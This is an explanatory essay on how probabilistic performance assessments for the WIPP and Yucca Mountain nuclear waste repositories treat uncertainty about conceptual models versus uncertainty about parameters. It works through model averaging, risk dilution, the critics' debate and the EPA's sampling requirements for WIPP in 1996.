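# Conceptual Model Uncertainty and Parameter Uncertainty in Probabilistic Performance Assessment

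## What a repository performance assessment calculates

A performance assessment calculates how a nuclear waste repository may release radioactivity over its regulatory period, and how uncertain that result is. For the two main American projects, the period is 10,000 years or longer, too long to test the prediction by observation. In *Mathematical and Numerical Approaches in Performance Assessment for Radioactive Waste Disposal*, Helton divides the task into four questions: what can happen at the site, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and how much confidence the first three answers deserve. He is a mathematician at Arizona State University who worked on these problems for Sandia National Laboratories, the government laboratory that carried out the 1996 assessment of one site and later led the work on the other.

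### The two repositories

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is the only working underground repository for nuclear waste in the United States. It lies in an ancient salt formation half a mile beneath southeastern New Mexico. It takes transuranic waste, which is lab coats, gloves, tools and other debris from the nuclear weapons programme contaminated with elements heavier than uranium. Salt creeps under load, and the designers expect it to close around the waste and seal it in. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies the site and recertifies it every five years, and each recertification requires a new performance assessment, according to Helton, Anderson and colleagues in *Uncertainty Analysis in the 1996 Performance Assessment*.

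WIPP has just taken its 15,000th shipment. On 4 December 2026, New Mexico moved to revoke WIPP's permit for storing hazardous waste, according to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026). The state wants the Department of Energy to ship deteriorating drums out of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the dispute has little to do with how the salt at WIPP will behave. The repository will keep operating while the state drafts a new permit.

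Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, has never taken any waste. *The Yucca Mountain Performance Assessment and Treatment of Uncertainty* (MacKinnon, 2007) describes a design that would hold 70,000 metric tons of waste, 90% of it spent fuel from commercial reactors, in about 12,000 metal packages placed in tunnels several hundred metres underground. Each package would have an outer layer of nickel alloy and a titanium shield above it to keep off dripping water. The regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the performance measure is the radiation dose to a hypothetical person about 18 kilometres away.

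The Yucca Mountain project has stalled. *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) describes the site as uncompleted and abandoned nearly 40 years after its designation. The Trump administration wants Congress to turn to states that volunteer to host waste. *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reports a Senate bill to rule the mountain out permanently, and *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes* (Boger, 2026) reports that Nevada Democrats in Congress were still pressing for repeal in October. The Yucca Mountain calculations are therefore now useful mostly as a record of method, while the WIPP calculations apply to a site that receives waste every week.

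### One assumption, from idea to number

Water is the main way for radioactive elements to get out of Yucca Mountain. Some of the rain that falls on the ridge soaks down past the tunnels to the water table. It could travel through the tiny pores of the rock or run down cracks.

Each of those is part of a conceptual model, which is the set of hypotheses, formed before any equations are written, about which features and processes matter in a system and how they interact. In *Guidelines for Developing and Documenting Alternative Conceptual Models*, a manual for the Yucca Mountain project, Rechard, McGregor and McCord (2002) include the simplified layout of the system's parts, the types of boundary and initial conditions, and the nature of the physical, chemical and biological processes. One such hypothesis is that water moves through the pores and the cracks carry none. Another is that water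 runs down the cracks and dissolved material seeps sideways into the rock beside them. If both agree with the available data, they are alternative conceptual models, and the NRC's rules require the assessors to consider such alternatives.

Next comes the mathematical model. In its barest form, the time water takes to travel a distance L through the pores is

t = Lθ / q

where q is the volume of water crossing each square metre in a year and θ is the fraction of the rock's volume that the moving water fills. The crack version can use the same formula for the water in the cracks, with θ now the tiny fraction of the volume that cracks take up. But it needs a second equation as well, for dissolved material diffusing into the rock on either side, and a term that links the two.

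Some round numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured at the site, show how much hangs on the choice. Let L be 300 metres and q be 10 millimetres a year. If the pores carry the water and θ is 0.1, the journey takes 3,000 years. If cracks filling one ten-thousandth of the rock carry all of it, the journey takes 3 years. (Diffusion into the rock would hold the dissolved material back for longer than that, by an amount the second equation has to supply.)

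Analysts then solve the equations. Rechard and colleagues call the solution and its implementation the computational model. Helton divides this into a numerical procedure that approximates the equations and a program that carries out the procedure. One such program is BRAGFLO, which calculates how gas and brine flow around the waste at WIPP. It can run different models depending on the input, so knowing which code the analysts used isn't enough to identify the hypotheses they adopted. Even a flawless solution of the pore equations doesn't show that flow through pores was the right hypothesis.

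The analyst assigns values to the parameters only at the last step, when applying the code to a particular site. A parameter is an input to a given model, such as θ or q, and parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about its value. If measurements on rock samples put θ between 0.05 and 0.2, the pore model gives travel times from 1,500 to 6,000 years, and no value of θ in that range gives a travel time of 3 years.

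The formula allows an analyst to widen the range until it reaches one ten-thousandth, but an analyst who took the range from rock samples would have no reason to. Widening it also wouldn't be enough, because the pore model has no term for material seeping out of a crack, and no input value can make up for that. Doubt about whether to include this process is conceptual model uncertainty, which means doubt about which conceptual model is right, including the possibility that none of those considered is.

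The hypothesis can also become hard to see. A detailed flow model is often too slow to run inside a calculation of the whole repository, so analysts replace it with a simpler model, called an abstraction. Rechard and colleagues mention that an abstraction can be a table of results from the detailed model. A reader of the final assessment may therefore see a table of travel times but not the decision about cracks that went into it.

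### Chance and lack of knowledge

Performance assessments separate uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty concerns chance events in the future, such as someone drilling into the repository. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about something the analysis treats as fixed, such as the permeability of a rock layer (how easily fluid passes through it). Helton and colleagues treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the system and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the analysts.

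A clear example of the first kind at WIPP is the possible future mining of nearby potash, a mineral used in fertiliser. Helton reports that the regulatory guidance to assessors was to treat this mining as random in time, at a rate of one in 10,000 per year. That gives a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of mining at least once in 10,000 years, which better measurements of the salt would not change.

MacKinnon's example of the second kind is the sorption coefficients at Yucca Mountain, which describe how strongly each radioactive element sticks to the rock it passes. The analysis assumes that each coefficient has a definite value, which the analysts don't know. More laboratory work could narrow the range of possible values.

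Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can both apply to a single event. When the next borehole will be drilled is a matter of chance, but an analyst may also be unsure of the average drilling rate, and that uncertainty is epistemic. The division between the two depends on what the analysis holds fixed, so it is partly the analysts' choice.

### The three components

Before calculating anything, the assessors go through long lists of features, events and processes and decide which to keep. At WIPP they could drop an item if the regulations excluded it, if it was too improbable, or if its consequences were too small. The remaining items go into a structure that Helton divides into three components.

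The first component is a probability distribution over possible futures. Each future is a list, which in MacKinnon's earthquake example for Yucca Mountain gives the number of earthquakes in 10,000 years, the time of each, and how fast each shakes the ground. Any one exact list has a probability of zero, just as any exact height does, so the probabilities attach to sets of futures, such as all those with two or more strong earthquakes before the year 5,000. This distribution represents the aleatory uncertainty and gives the answers to the first two of the four questions.

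The second component is a model that computes the consequence of each future. Mathematically, it is a function f that takes a future x and returns a release or a dose f(x). In practice, f is a chain of programs, each using the output of the one before it. The choice between pores and cracks is part of f.

The third is a probability distribution over the uncertain inputs to the other two. It represents the epistemic uncertainty and is used to answer the question about confidence. Analysts can sometimes derive these distributions from data with formal statistics, but Helton says the distributions typically need some kind of expert review.

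### Sampling, and how to read the result

Take the inputs as fixed for a moment. The analysts want the probability that the release exceeds some size R. An exact answer would mean adding up the probabilities of all the futures for which f(x) is greater than R, and the functions are far too complicated for that. Monte Carlo sampling gets an approximate answer by brute force. The computer draws a large number of futures at random from the first component, finds the release for each, and counts:

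probability of a release above R ≈ (sampled futures with f(x) > R) / (all sampled futures)

Repeating the count for every R gives a curve called the complementary cumulative distribution function, or CCDF. The horizontal axis shows the size of the release, and the vertical axis shows the probability of exceeding it. If 200 out of 1,000 futures release more than 0.01 units and 10 release more than 1 unit, the curve passes through a probability of 0.2 at 0.01 and falls to 0.01 at 1. The EPA's limit for WIPP is a line on the same graph, and the curve has to stay below it. Helton prefers the CCDF to an average release because the average, though simpler to report, loses so much information. It would merge a likely small leak with an unlikely large one.

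Running the full chain of programs for every sampled future would take too long, so the analysts run it for a small number of futures and use those results to estimate the rest. This adds another approximation.

Changing an input such as permeability changes f and moves the whole curve. The calculation therefore has an outer loop that repeatedly draws a set of inputs from the third component and builds a complete CCDF for it, producing a bundle of curves. The shape of each curve shows the effect of chance, and the distance between the curves shows the effect of not knowing the inputs. Analysts usually summarise the bundle with a mean curve and a few percentiles. The Yucca Mountain version averages over the futures to get an expected dose for each year, then plots one history of expected dose for each set of inputs.

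Each pass through the outer loop requires solving the flow equations again, so the analysts want to learn as much as they can from a small sample. They use Latin hypercube sampling, a form of Monte Carlo sampling that divides each input's range into equally probable intervals and draws one value from each. For a sample of ten, the computer draws ten permeabilities, ten sorption coefficients, and ten values of every other input. It then combines these at random into ten sets, each containing one value of every input, and uses each value only once.

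A Latin hypercube sample of ten points always includes a value from the top tenth of an input's distribution, whereas ten simple random draws would miss that tenth about 35% of the time. The sample covers combinations of values much less well, because ten points can include very few of the ways in which dozens of inputs might turn out together. Still, Helton reports that the method gives less variable results than simple random sampling and has been stable in several large analyses.

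### Where the assessment fits in a safety case

Deciding that a repository is safe takes more than these calculations. The developer also has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that a safety case should follow a system from the start of development to decommissioning.

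The American repository programmes mostly used other names for the package, a "compliance certification application" at WIPP and a "license application" at Yucca Mountain, but the performance assessment has the same role in it. It supplies the numbers for the claim that releases or doses will stay within the limit. Rechard and colleagues describe the Yucca Mountain assessment as one part of the information that would go to the NRC, and give the standard of proof as "reasonable expectation". Other evidence has to support the calculation's assumptions, for example that the programs solve their equations correctly and that the screening left out nothing important.

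The choice between pores and cracks is harder to place. It isn't a chance event, so it doesn't belong in the first component. The second component contains whichever model the analysts chose, but not how unsure they were of that choice. The third could include the choice, because Helton defines "parameter" there broadly enough to cover a label for alternative models, so one of the sampled inputs could switch between pores and cracks. But the switch can only select a model that someone has already built, and Helton's account of this component assumes that the right setting of the inputs would give appropriate results.

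Other authors either don't treat conceptual model uncertainty as a separate category or exclude it. MacKinnon lists four kinds of uncertainty in the Yucca Mountain assessment (completeness, aleatory, epistemic and numerical) and doesn't name conceptual model uncertainty among them. *Numerical uncertainty identification, classification and quantification in radioactive waste management* (Brendler and Pospiech, 2025), a survey of European practice, leaves out uncertainty about whether analysts have selected the correct model. That leaves the question of which of the three components includes uncertainty about the model when analysts run an assessment.

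## The argument that parameter sampling hides doubt about the model

Unless the analysts build in a switch between flow through pores and flow through cracks, their choice becomes part of the function f, the second component of an assessment, and stays fixed while the computer draws its samples. Critics of performance assessment object that the resulting curves, which appear to show how uncertain the result is, show only how uncertain it would be if f were right.

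### Every sample depends on the model

Helton writes the probability that a release c exceeds some size C as

prob(c > C | v)

where v is one set of values for the uncertain inputs (his own symbol is different) and the vertical bar means "given". The result also depends on the model M, which usually goes unwritten because it never changes during the run. Putting M in, and averaging over the inputs, gives the distribution of a result y such as a dose:

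p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | v, M) p(v | M) dv

Even the distribution of the inputs depends on the model, M, because the model determines what the inputs are. For example, crack width is not an input to a model without cracks.

Sampling approximates this integral. With simple random sampling, the error in the estimated mean shrinks as one over the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs halves the error. With infinitely many runs, the analysts would know p(y | M) exactly. But the probability that M is right, p(M), doesn't appear in the integral, and no number of runs can change it. Evidence about M has to come from other sources, such as comparing its predictions with measurements.

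The 1996 WIPP assessment shows how easy it is to confuse the two. The analysts drew three separate Latin hypercube samples, each with 100 sets of values for 57 uncertain inputs. The results agreed closely, and Helton reports no case where the three samples would have led to different assessments of the site. He notes that the comparison tests the stability of a numerical integration. The agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the assessment is reliable, but a wrong hypothesis built into f would have affected all three samples alike, and their results would still have agreed.

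Current engineering guidance has the same restriction. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) explain how to calculate the probability that a structure fails. They use a function g that is negative when the structure fails, and in their worked example g is the structure's strength minus the load on it. If strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, the failure probability is about 0.27%. They then treat those four numbers as uncertain. They acknowledge that engineers can also be unsure of g, but set that aside and concentrate on the inputs, which they consider representative of many engineering cases. Changing the four numbers cannot account for a structure that fails in some way other than overload.

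### Averaging over several models

Suppose the analysts have several candidate models, M₁ to M_K, and assign each a probability. These probabilities are the model weights w₁ to w_K, and they add up to 1. The distribution of the result is then a mixture:

p(y) = w₁ p(y | M₁) + w₂ p(y | M₂) + … + w_K p(y | M_K)

If model k has mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, the mean of the mixture, μ, is the weighted average of the μ_k. The variance splits into two sums:

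total variance = Σ w_k σ_k² + Σ w_k (μ_k − μ)²

The first sum is the within-model variance, which comes from uncertain parameters. The second is the between-model variance, which comes from differences among the models' means. Analysts who run a single model compute only one of the σ_k² in the first sum and no part of the second.

Some invented numbers show what this can do to a decision. Model A predicts a dose of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and model B predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 3. Both distributions are normal. The analysts think A is probably right and give it a weight of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for B. Then:

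mean = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

within-model variance = 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 3² = 0.98

between-model variance = 0.9 × (1 − 1.9)² + 0.1 × (10 − 1.9)² = 7.29

About 88% of the total variance comes from disagreement between the models. (For a real site, finding this share requires running rival models on the same data.) Suppose the regulator sets a limit of 5.

| | Mean dose | Variance | Chance of exceeding 5 |
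|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 1 | 0.09 | about 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Model B alone | 10 | 9 | 95% |
| Mixture | 1.9 | 8.27 | 9.5% |

The mean of the mixture is well below the limit, yet there is almost a one in ten chance that the dose exceeds it. Practically all of that chance comes from B. For A, a dose of 5 is more than 13 standard deviations above the mean, so analysts who sampled only A would not expect to see such a dose even in a billion runs.

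The result then depends largely on which summary of the mixture the regulator uses. The 90th percentile dose is about 2, well below the limit of 5, but the 95th is 10, twice the limit. The mean isn't very sensitive to a minority model either, and stays below 5 until B's weight reaches 44%.

Running a single model doesn't always understate the uncertainty. Analysts who sampled only B would get a variance of 9, which is larger than the mixture's. If A is right, their result would be far too pessimistic. If two models have the same mean, the between-model variance is zero.

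### When the mean is good enough

Someone could also reply that the mean is the right measure. If harm is proportional to dose, expected harm depends only on the mean dose, and 1.9 is below 5.

In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel of earthquake hazard experts explains when this reply holds. If the mean is unlikely to change over the life of a project, the panel says, decisions should rest on the mean alone. If new information could change it, decisions should account for the possible changes, because strengthening a finished building after the estimated hazard rises is expensive, while a fall in the estimate brings only a modest gain.

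In the two-model example, research that settled which model is right would move the mean to 1 with probability 0.9, or to 10 with probability 0.1. The variance of that future mean is 7.29, the same as the between-model variance. The between-model variance therefore measures how much the official estimate may change once the right model is known. For a repository, the equivalent of strengthening a finished building might be retrieving the waste.

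### Risk dilution

Widening the uncertainty in the inputs or adding models can also lower the calculated mean risk, making a site look safer. This effect is called risk dilution.

Take two models that both predict a peak dose of 10. In one the peak comes after 20,000 years and in the other after 200,000 years, and each predicts almost no dose at the time of the other's peak. With equal weights, the average curve has two peaks of 5. If the limit is 8, both models fail and their average passes. In symbols, with D_k(t) for the dose that model k predicts at time t,

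max over t of Σ w_k D_k(t) ≤ Σ w_k × (max over t of D_k(t))

Here the peak of the mean (the left side) is 5, and the mean of the peaks (the right side) is 10.

Uncertain inputs have the same effect within a single model. Suppose a model predicts a dose of 10 that lasts 1,000 years, but the analysts don't know when it starts. If every start year within a 1,000-year window is equally likely, the mean curve still reaches 10, but if the window is 10,000 years, it never gets above 1. Knowing less about the site therefore lowers the reported peak, and better data that narrowed the window would raise it.

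The average curve is still valid. Given what the analysts know, a person living 20,000 years from now in the two-model case has an expected dose of about 5, and a regulator may reasonably want to limit the risk to a person living in any particular year. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the curve that doses above 5 are unlikely, because both models predict a dose of 10 at some point.

How much of this dilution can occur depends on the form of the standard. Ewing, a geologist who reviewed the assessments for WIPP and Yucca Mountain, describes both American versions in *Standards & Regulations for the Geologic Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2011), a paper for a federal commission on nuclear waste. The EPA's containment rule for WIPP limits the total release over 10,000 years, so a release counts the same in year 2,000 as in year 8,000. Doubt about timing can dilute it only if some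 of it might come after the period ends. The final standard for Yucca Mountain limits the annual dose to 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem from then until one million years. Peaks can spread out much more in an average of annual doses over such a long period. Ewing separately objects to the higher limit, which he calls an unusual response to uncertainty.

The way analysts count models can also cause dilution. If they weight every model equally and use only model B, the mean dose is 10. Adding model A, which gives a dose of 1, lowers the mean to 5.5, still above a limit of 5. Adding a slightly altered copy of A lowers it to 4, and the site passes even though the analysts have learned nothing new about it.

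### The dispute over performance assessment

The published argument started well before Ewing's 2011 paper. Konikow and Ewing (1999) raised the question in *Is a probabilistic performance assessment enough?*, a two-page article in the journal *Groundwater*. In the same year, *Performance assessments of nuclear waste repositories* (Ewing, 1999), which Ewing wrote with Konikow, Tierney and Rechard (the lead author of the Yucca Mountain manual on alternative models), presented the disagreement as a dialogue between two "skeptics" and two "proponents".

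The sceptics accept that a performance assessment helps to organise the research a site needs, but they call the process, at least as then practised, essentially unscientific. They argue that the conceptual model can be so uncertain that the results deserve confidence only over short periods, whereas deep burial is meant to isolate waste for long periods.

The proponents accept the word "unscientific" in a narrow sense. They see a performance assessment as an engineering analysis, which uses existing knowledge to support a public decision and doesn't try to discover anything about nature. They think simple but scientifically acceptable models can give regulators useful and objective information. They also say that virtually all the scientific content of an assessment enters while analysts are building the models. This concedes a good deal to the sceptics, because if so, the thousands of runs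 that follow can't make up for a mistake in building the models.

Ewing later took a firmer position. In *Performance Assessments of Geologic Repositories for High-Level Nuclear Waste*, Ewing (2004) listed doubt about the conceptual model as a source of uncertainty, alongside doubt about scenarios and data. He argued that a chain of tightly linked, non-linear models may behave unpredictably, and concluded that an assessment is necessary for understanding a site but isn't enough to call it safe. In 2011, drawing on his reviews of assessments, he put the wrong conceptual model first in a list of eight sources of error and said that assessments generally don't deal adequately with doubt about the conceptual model.

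The argument seems too strong in one place, the claim in Ewing's 2004 paper that uncertainty in the whole analysis must increase with time. In the pore and crack example, water reaches the water table after 3,000 years in one model and after 3 in the other, so the models differ on whether it has arrived by year 100, but in both it has arrived by year 10,000. Ewing himself says in the 2011 paper that the problem gets simpler over long periods, because many of the troublesome elements will have decayed. Doubt about the model can be greatest early, late or in between, depending on what the models differ on.

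*Expert suggests way of assessing safety of nuclear waste disposal site* (Ross-Flanigan, 2000) reports that one critic, Ewing, wanted each barrier, including the canisters, the rock and the groundwater flow, to be evaluated separately, in addition to the overall calculation. The Department of Energy had recently declared that its analysis of Yucca Mountain had found no "show stoppers". Ewing replied that the uncertainties were so large that the analysis might not be able to detect one. Comparing the site to an aeroplane, he asked who would board one that good engineers had modelled but nobody had ever flown.

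The 2011 paper gives an example in which the rules cover 2,000 years and the canisters should last 5,000. Ewing would also require releases to stay within the limit with no canisters at all, even though the canisters alone might seem to be enough. This test would catch an assessment that depends entirely on an optimistic assumption about how long the metal lasts.

But it still needs a model of the rock, and the barriers may not be as independent as they look. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, point out that lack of knowledge can make random events depend on each other. Suppose two barriers each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. But if the 10% is really the probability that water runs down cracks, and both barriers fail if it does, the chance of losing both is 10%. Evaluating the barriers separately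 would give the correct figure for each but understate the chance of losing both, unless someone noticed that the two figures rest on the same hypothesis.

### Model choice as one more uncertain input

The most direct reply to the conditional argument is that analysts don't have to hold M fixed and can sample it too, using Helton's label for alternative models. In the two-model example, the label would have the value A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A Latin hypercube sample of 100 would then contain exactly 90 runs of A and 10 of B, and the results would show both groups. The ordinary procedure gives the mixture formula without new mathematics.

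This reply counters the claim that probabilistic assessment cannot represent doubt about the model, but it does not show whether analysts have used the method that way. A modelling strategy for the NRC's licensing staff lists an incompletely defined conceptual framework as a source of uncertainty in addition to the parameters, so the regulator's reviewers had reason to ask about model uncertainty.

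The weights have to come from somewhere. Analysts can ask experts for them, and measurements can then update them by Bayes' rule:

new weight of model k ∝ old weight of model k × p(data | M_k)

In the example, a measurement ten times as probable under B as under A would raise B's weight from 10% to 53%. The mean dose would rise to 5.7 and exceed the limit.

But such measurements may be hard to get. Alternative conceptual models are by definition consistent with the available data, and if they predict the data about equally well, Bayes' rule barely changes the weights the experts assigned. A model's fit to past data can also be a poor guide to how well it will predict. *Addressing Conceptual Model Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Model Prediction Errors* (Carrera and Pool, 2014) compared two kinds of model of the Mar del Plata aquifer in Argentina, which has extensive data going back nearly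 a century. One kind divided the aquifer into zones on geological grounds, and the other used a statistical procedure to assign the rock's properties across the aquifer. Both fitted the calibration data about equally well, so weights based on that fit would have been roughly equal, but the geological models predicted much better.

Carrera and Pool also found that the many random versions of the statistical model stayed too close to the most likely one, so an analyst who took their spread as the full uncertainty would have underestimated it. They blame the way people apply the statistical method, which tends to leave out geological understanding, not the method itself.

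### Models that aren't on the list

The critics' best answer to Helton is that weights that add up to 1 leave no probability for a model that nobody has proposed. Carrera and Pool likewise complain that existing methods for evaluating conceptual model uncertainty depend heavily on the modeller's ingenuity in coming up with alternatives.

The analysts could reserve a weight w₀ for the possibility that every model on the list is wrong:

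p(y) = (1 − w₀) × (mixture of the listed models) + w₀ × p(y | none of them)

Nobody can calculate the last term, but with w₀ at 0.05, the chance of exceeding the limit of 5 in the example still lies between 9% and 14%, whatever the missing model turns out to be. The mean has no such upper bound, since a 5% chance of an unknown dose could add any amount to it. A regulator worried about missing models therefore has a reason to consider the probability of exceeding the limit as well as the mean. Choosing w₀ is still a judgement, but a record of how often field data have overturned earlier models could inform it.

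Taylor, Murnane and colleagues (2013) argue in *Epistemic Uncertainty, Rival Models, and Closure* that weighted combinations of rival models lead to serious contradictions and biases in estimates of catastrophe risk. They instead start from one preferred model and look for the rivals that differ from it most while remaining credible.

Gallegos and Brown, two Sandia analysts, turn a similar idea into a rule for approving a site in *A Framework for Treating Uncertainty to Facilitate Waste Disposal Decision Making*. They would run the Monte Carlo calculation separately for each model of concern and accept the site only if it complies under every model consistent with the data. They illustrate this with three hypothetical models and a limit of 25 millirem. All the doses from the first model are below the limit, so it needs no more work. The second gives doses over the limit, but better measurements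 of its inputs might bring them under. For the third, no measurement of the inputs would help, and the site can pass only if someone refutes one of the model's assumptions, for example that the contamination moves in only one dimension.

In the two-model example, this rule would reject the site until someone refuted B or narrowed its range enough, and B's weight of 0.1 wouldn't matter. Adding ten more copies of A wouldn't change the decision, so the rule avoids dilution. But a single far-fetched model can block a good site for as long as nobody can refute it, so people would argue about whether a model belongs on the list instead of how much weight it deserves.

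The rule doesn't solve the problem of missing models either. Gallegos and Brown say that new data should only narrow the range of results or shift it downwards, because the first round of analysis has already accounted for all the uncertainty. That is true only if the first round included the right model; otherwise, new data can move the results above the original range.

### The line between chance and lack of knowledge

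Doubt about the model also affects how to read the bundle of CCDFs. The shape of each curve represents chance, and the distance between curves represents lack of knowledge. Several authors argue that this division depends on the model.

Winkler (1996) argues in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment* that, at a basic level, "uncertainty is uncertainty", and that the supposed types reflect practical decisions about how to structure a model and where to gather information. He would rather deal with those decisions directly. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen keep the distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. They find the distinction useful within a model because it shows where more work could reduce uncertainty.

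The National Academies panel gives an example from earthquakes in the eastern United States. One model treats them as random events spread evenly over a region. Another contains an uncertain number of faults, with uncertain positions and stresses. Since geologists know little about these faults, both models give about the same mean hazard. But the fault model contains many more unknowns, so it has much more epistemic uncertainty. Its percentile curves look very different, and even the median changes. Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization*, state that simpler models generally have more aleatory and less epistemic uncertainty than complex ones.

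The two-model example shows the effect on a CCDF if, for simplicity, analysts treat the spread within each model as chance. If they also treat the choice between A and B as chance, as though the rock might develop cracks at random in the future, every curve in the bundle shows a 9.5% chance of exceeding 5. If they instead treat the choice as a fixed fact that they don't know, nine-tenths of the curves show almost no chance of exceeding 5, and the other tenth show a 95% chance. The mean curve is at 9.5% in both cases, but the 95th percentile curve goes from 9.5% to 95%. Analysts can therefore pull the curves in a bundle closer together by choosing a simpler model, without learning anything about the site.

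## How the WIPP assessment separated chance from lack of knowledge

The analysts who assessed WIPP in 1996 had to separate chance from lack of knowledge in a calculation that would help decide whether the site could open. The Department of Energy submitted the results to the EPA that October. In 2000 the analysts published the calculation in a series of papers, with enough detail for readers to trace where they placed each uncertainty and which ones they left out.

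### What the EPA required

The limits come from section 191.13 of the EPA's rules for nuclear waste disposal (40 CFR 191), and they apply to the total release over 10,000 years. Each radioactive isotope has its own limit, so the rule combines them into one number, the normalised release:

R = Σ (Qᵢ / Lᵢ) × (1,000,000 / C)

Here Qᵢ is the amount of isotope i that escapes, Lᵢ is its limit, and C is the amount of transuranic waste in the repository, all in curies, a unit of radioactivity. Helton, Anderson and colleagues put C at 3.44 million curies in *Conceptual Structure of the 1996 Performance Assessment*. If an isotope's limit were 100 curies and nothing else escaped, R would reach 1 once 344 curies of it had escaped.

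The chance that R exceeds 1 must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance that it exceeds 10 must be less than 1 in 1,000. The standard of proof is a "reasonable expectation", because the EPA accepted that nobody can prove in the ordinary sense how a repository will behave for so long.

Those limits apply to a single CCDF. Section 194.34, which the EPA wrote for WIPP in 1996, deals with the whole family of CCDFs that results when the inputs are uncertain. The Department of Energy had to assign probability distributions to the uncertain parameters, draw random samples from the full range of those distributions, and display every CCDF. It had to generate enough CCDFs that, at releases of both 1 and 10, the highest had at least a 95% chance of exceeding the 99th percentile of all the CCDFs the method could generate. It also had to show with 95% statistical confidence that the mean CCDF met the limits.

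Only the mean curve has to meet the EPA's limits. Suppose that for one set of inputs in ten, the chance of R exceeding 1 is 50%, and that for the rest it is zero. The mean chance is then 5%, and the site passes even though a tenth of the curves cross the limit line. In *Regulatory Basis for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Performance*, Howard, Crawford and colleagues report that the EPA chose the mean because the median would ignore how far unlikely input values skew the results, and a higher percentile would give those values too much weight. The mean curve is the same however analysts divide the uncertainty between chance and lack of knowledge, so separating the two changes what the graph shows but not whether the site passes.

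### What one future contains

Nearly all of the calculated risk at WIPP comes from people drilling into it. Howard and colleagues report that only 9 of 300 model runs without intrusion gave any contamination above a tiny threshold. When the analysts screened possible events, exploratory drilling was the only disruption both likely and serious enough to include, though the EPA's rules also required them to include potash mining.

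A future is therefore a list of boreholes, plus a date for the mining if it happens. Helton, Davis and Johnson, in *Characterization of Stochastic Uncertainty in the 1996 Performance Assessment*, describe how the computer generates one. Drilling is random in time and space, at an average rate that the EPA told the assessors to take from the past 100 years of drilling in the surrounding Delaware Basin. That record gave 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years. The bank of earth that will mark the site encloses 0.6285 square kilometres, so the rate inside it is

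46.8 × 0.6285 / 10,000 = 0.00294 boreholes a year

or about one every 340 years. This full rate applies only after year 700. The assessors assumed that active control of the site would prevent all drilling for the first 100 years. From year 100 to year 700 they assumed that markers and other passive controls would cut the rate to a hundredth, or 0.0000294 a year. An average future has about 27 boreholes, practically all of them after year 700.

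The computer picks the drilling times one after another. At a constant rate λ, it draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and makes the wait until the next borehole

Δt = −ln(1 − r) / λ

so at the full rate a draw of 0.5 gives a wait of 236 years. It stops when it passes year 10,000.

More random draws determine the details of each borehole. The chance of hitting the excavated area, where the waste is, is 0.209, which is that area's share of the ground inside the bank. The chance of hitting pressurised brine in the rock below the repository is 0.08. The drillers then seal the hole with two plugs (68% of the time), three plugs (30%) or one continuous plug (2%). Most drums stand in stacks of three, so a borehole through a stack hits waste from three sources, which the computer picks at random from a list of 569.

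These figures imply that an average future has between five and six boreholes through the excavated area. The chance that at least one borehole hits both the excavated area and the brine within 10,000 years is about 37%.

*Computational Structure of a Performance Assessment Involving Stochastic and Subjective Uncertainty* (Helton, 1996) described the method in June of that year, while the final calculations were still running, and some of the figures changed late.

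| | June 1996 | Papers of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling rate after year 700 | 0.00294 a year | 0.00294 a year |
| Chance that a borehole hits the waste area | 0.20 | 0.209 |
| Chance that it hits pressurised brine | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mining rate | 0.0001 a year throughout | 0 until year 100, 0.000001 until year 700, then 0.0001 |
| Transuranic waste | 4.07 million curies | 3.44 million curies |

The new mining rate makes little difference, since it lowers the chance of mining within 10,000 years from 63% to 61%. The waste figure matters more because it is in the denominator of R, so a given release in curies adds 18% more to R in the final version.

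### Ten thousand futures for each curve

For each set of inputs, the analysts drew 10,000 futures to build the CCDF. They needed a sample this large to test the curve against the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the curve just touched that limit, about ten of the 10,000 futures would have R above 10. With only 1,000 futures, about one would, and the count would depend mostly on chance.

Each run of BRAGFLO took one to two hours, according to Helton, so the analysts ran it for only six cases per set of inputs: no borehole, a single borehole at year 350 or year 1,000 (each with and without pressurised brine), and a pair of boreholes at years 800 and 2,000. They ran a quicker program for the solid waste that drilling brings up, covering 52 cases. They then used algebra and interpolation to calculate the releases for all 10,000 futures.

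The assessment therefore estimates the results for a future with 27 boreholes from flow calculations that include at most two. This is also a modelling assumption, and it stays the same whatever values the uncertain inputs take.

### Three hundred curves

The outer loop changes the inputs. Helton, Martell and Tierney describe where these came from in *Characterization of Subjective Uncertainty in the 1996 Performance Assessment*. The models needed 1,470 numbers to describe the site, the waste and the physical processes. Of these, 409 came from field and laboratory experiments for the site, 89 from the waste inventory, and 256 from handbooks and published literature. For the other 716, almost half the total, the analysts had to rely on the professional judgement of the project's own investigators.

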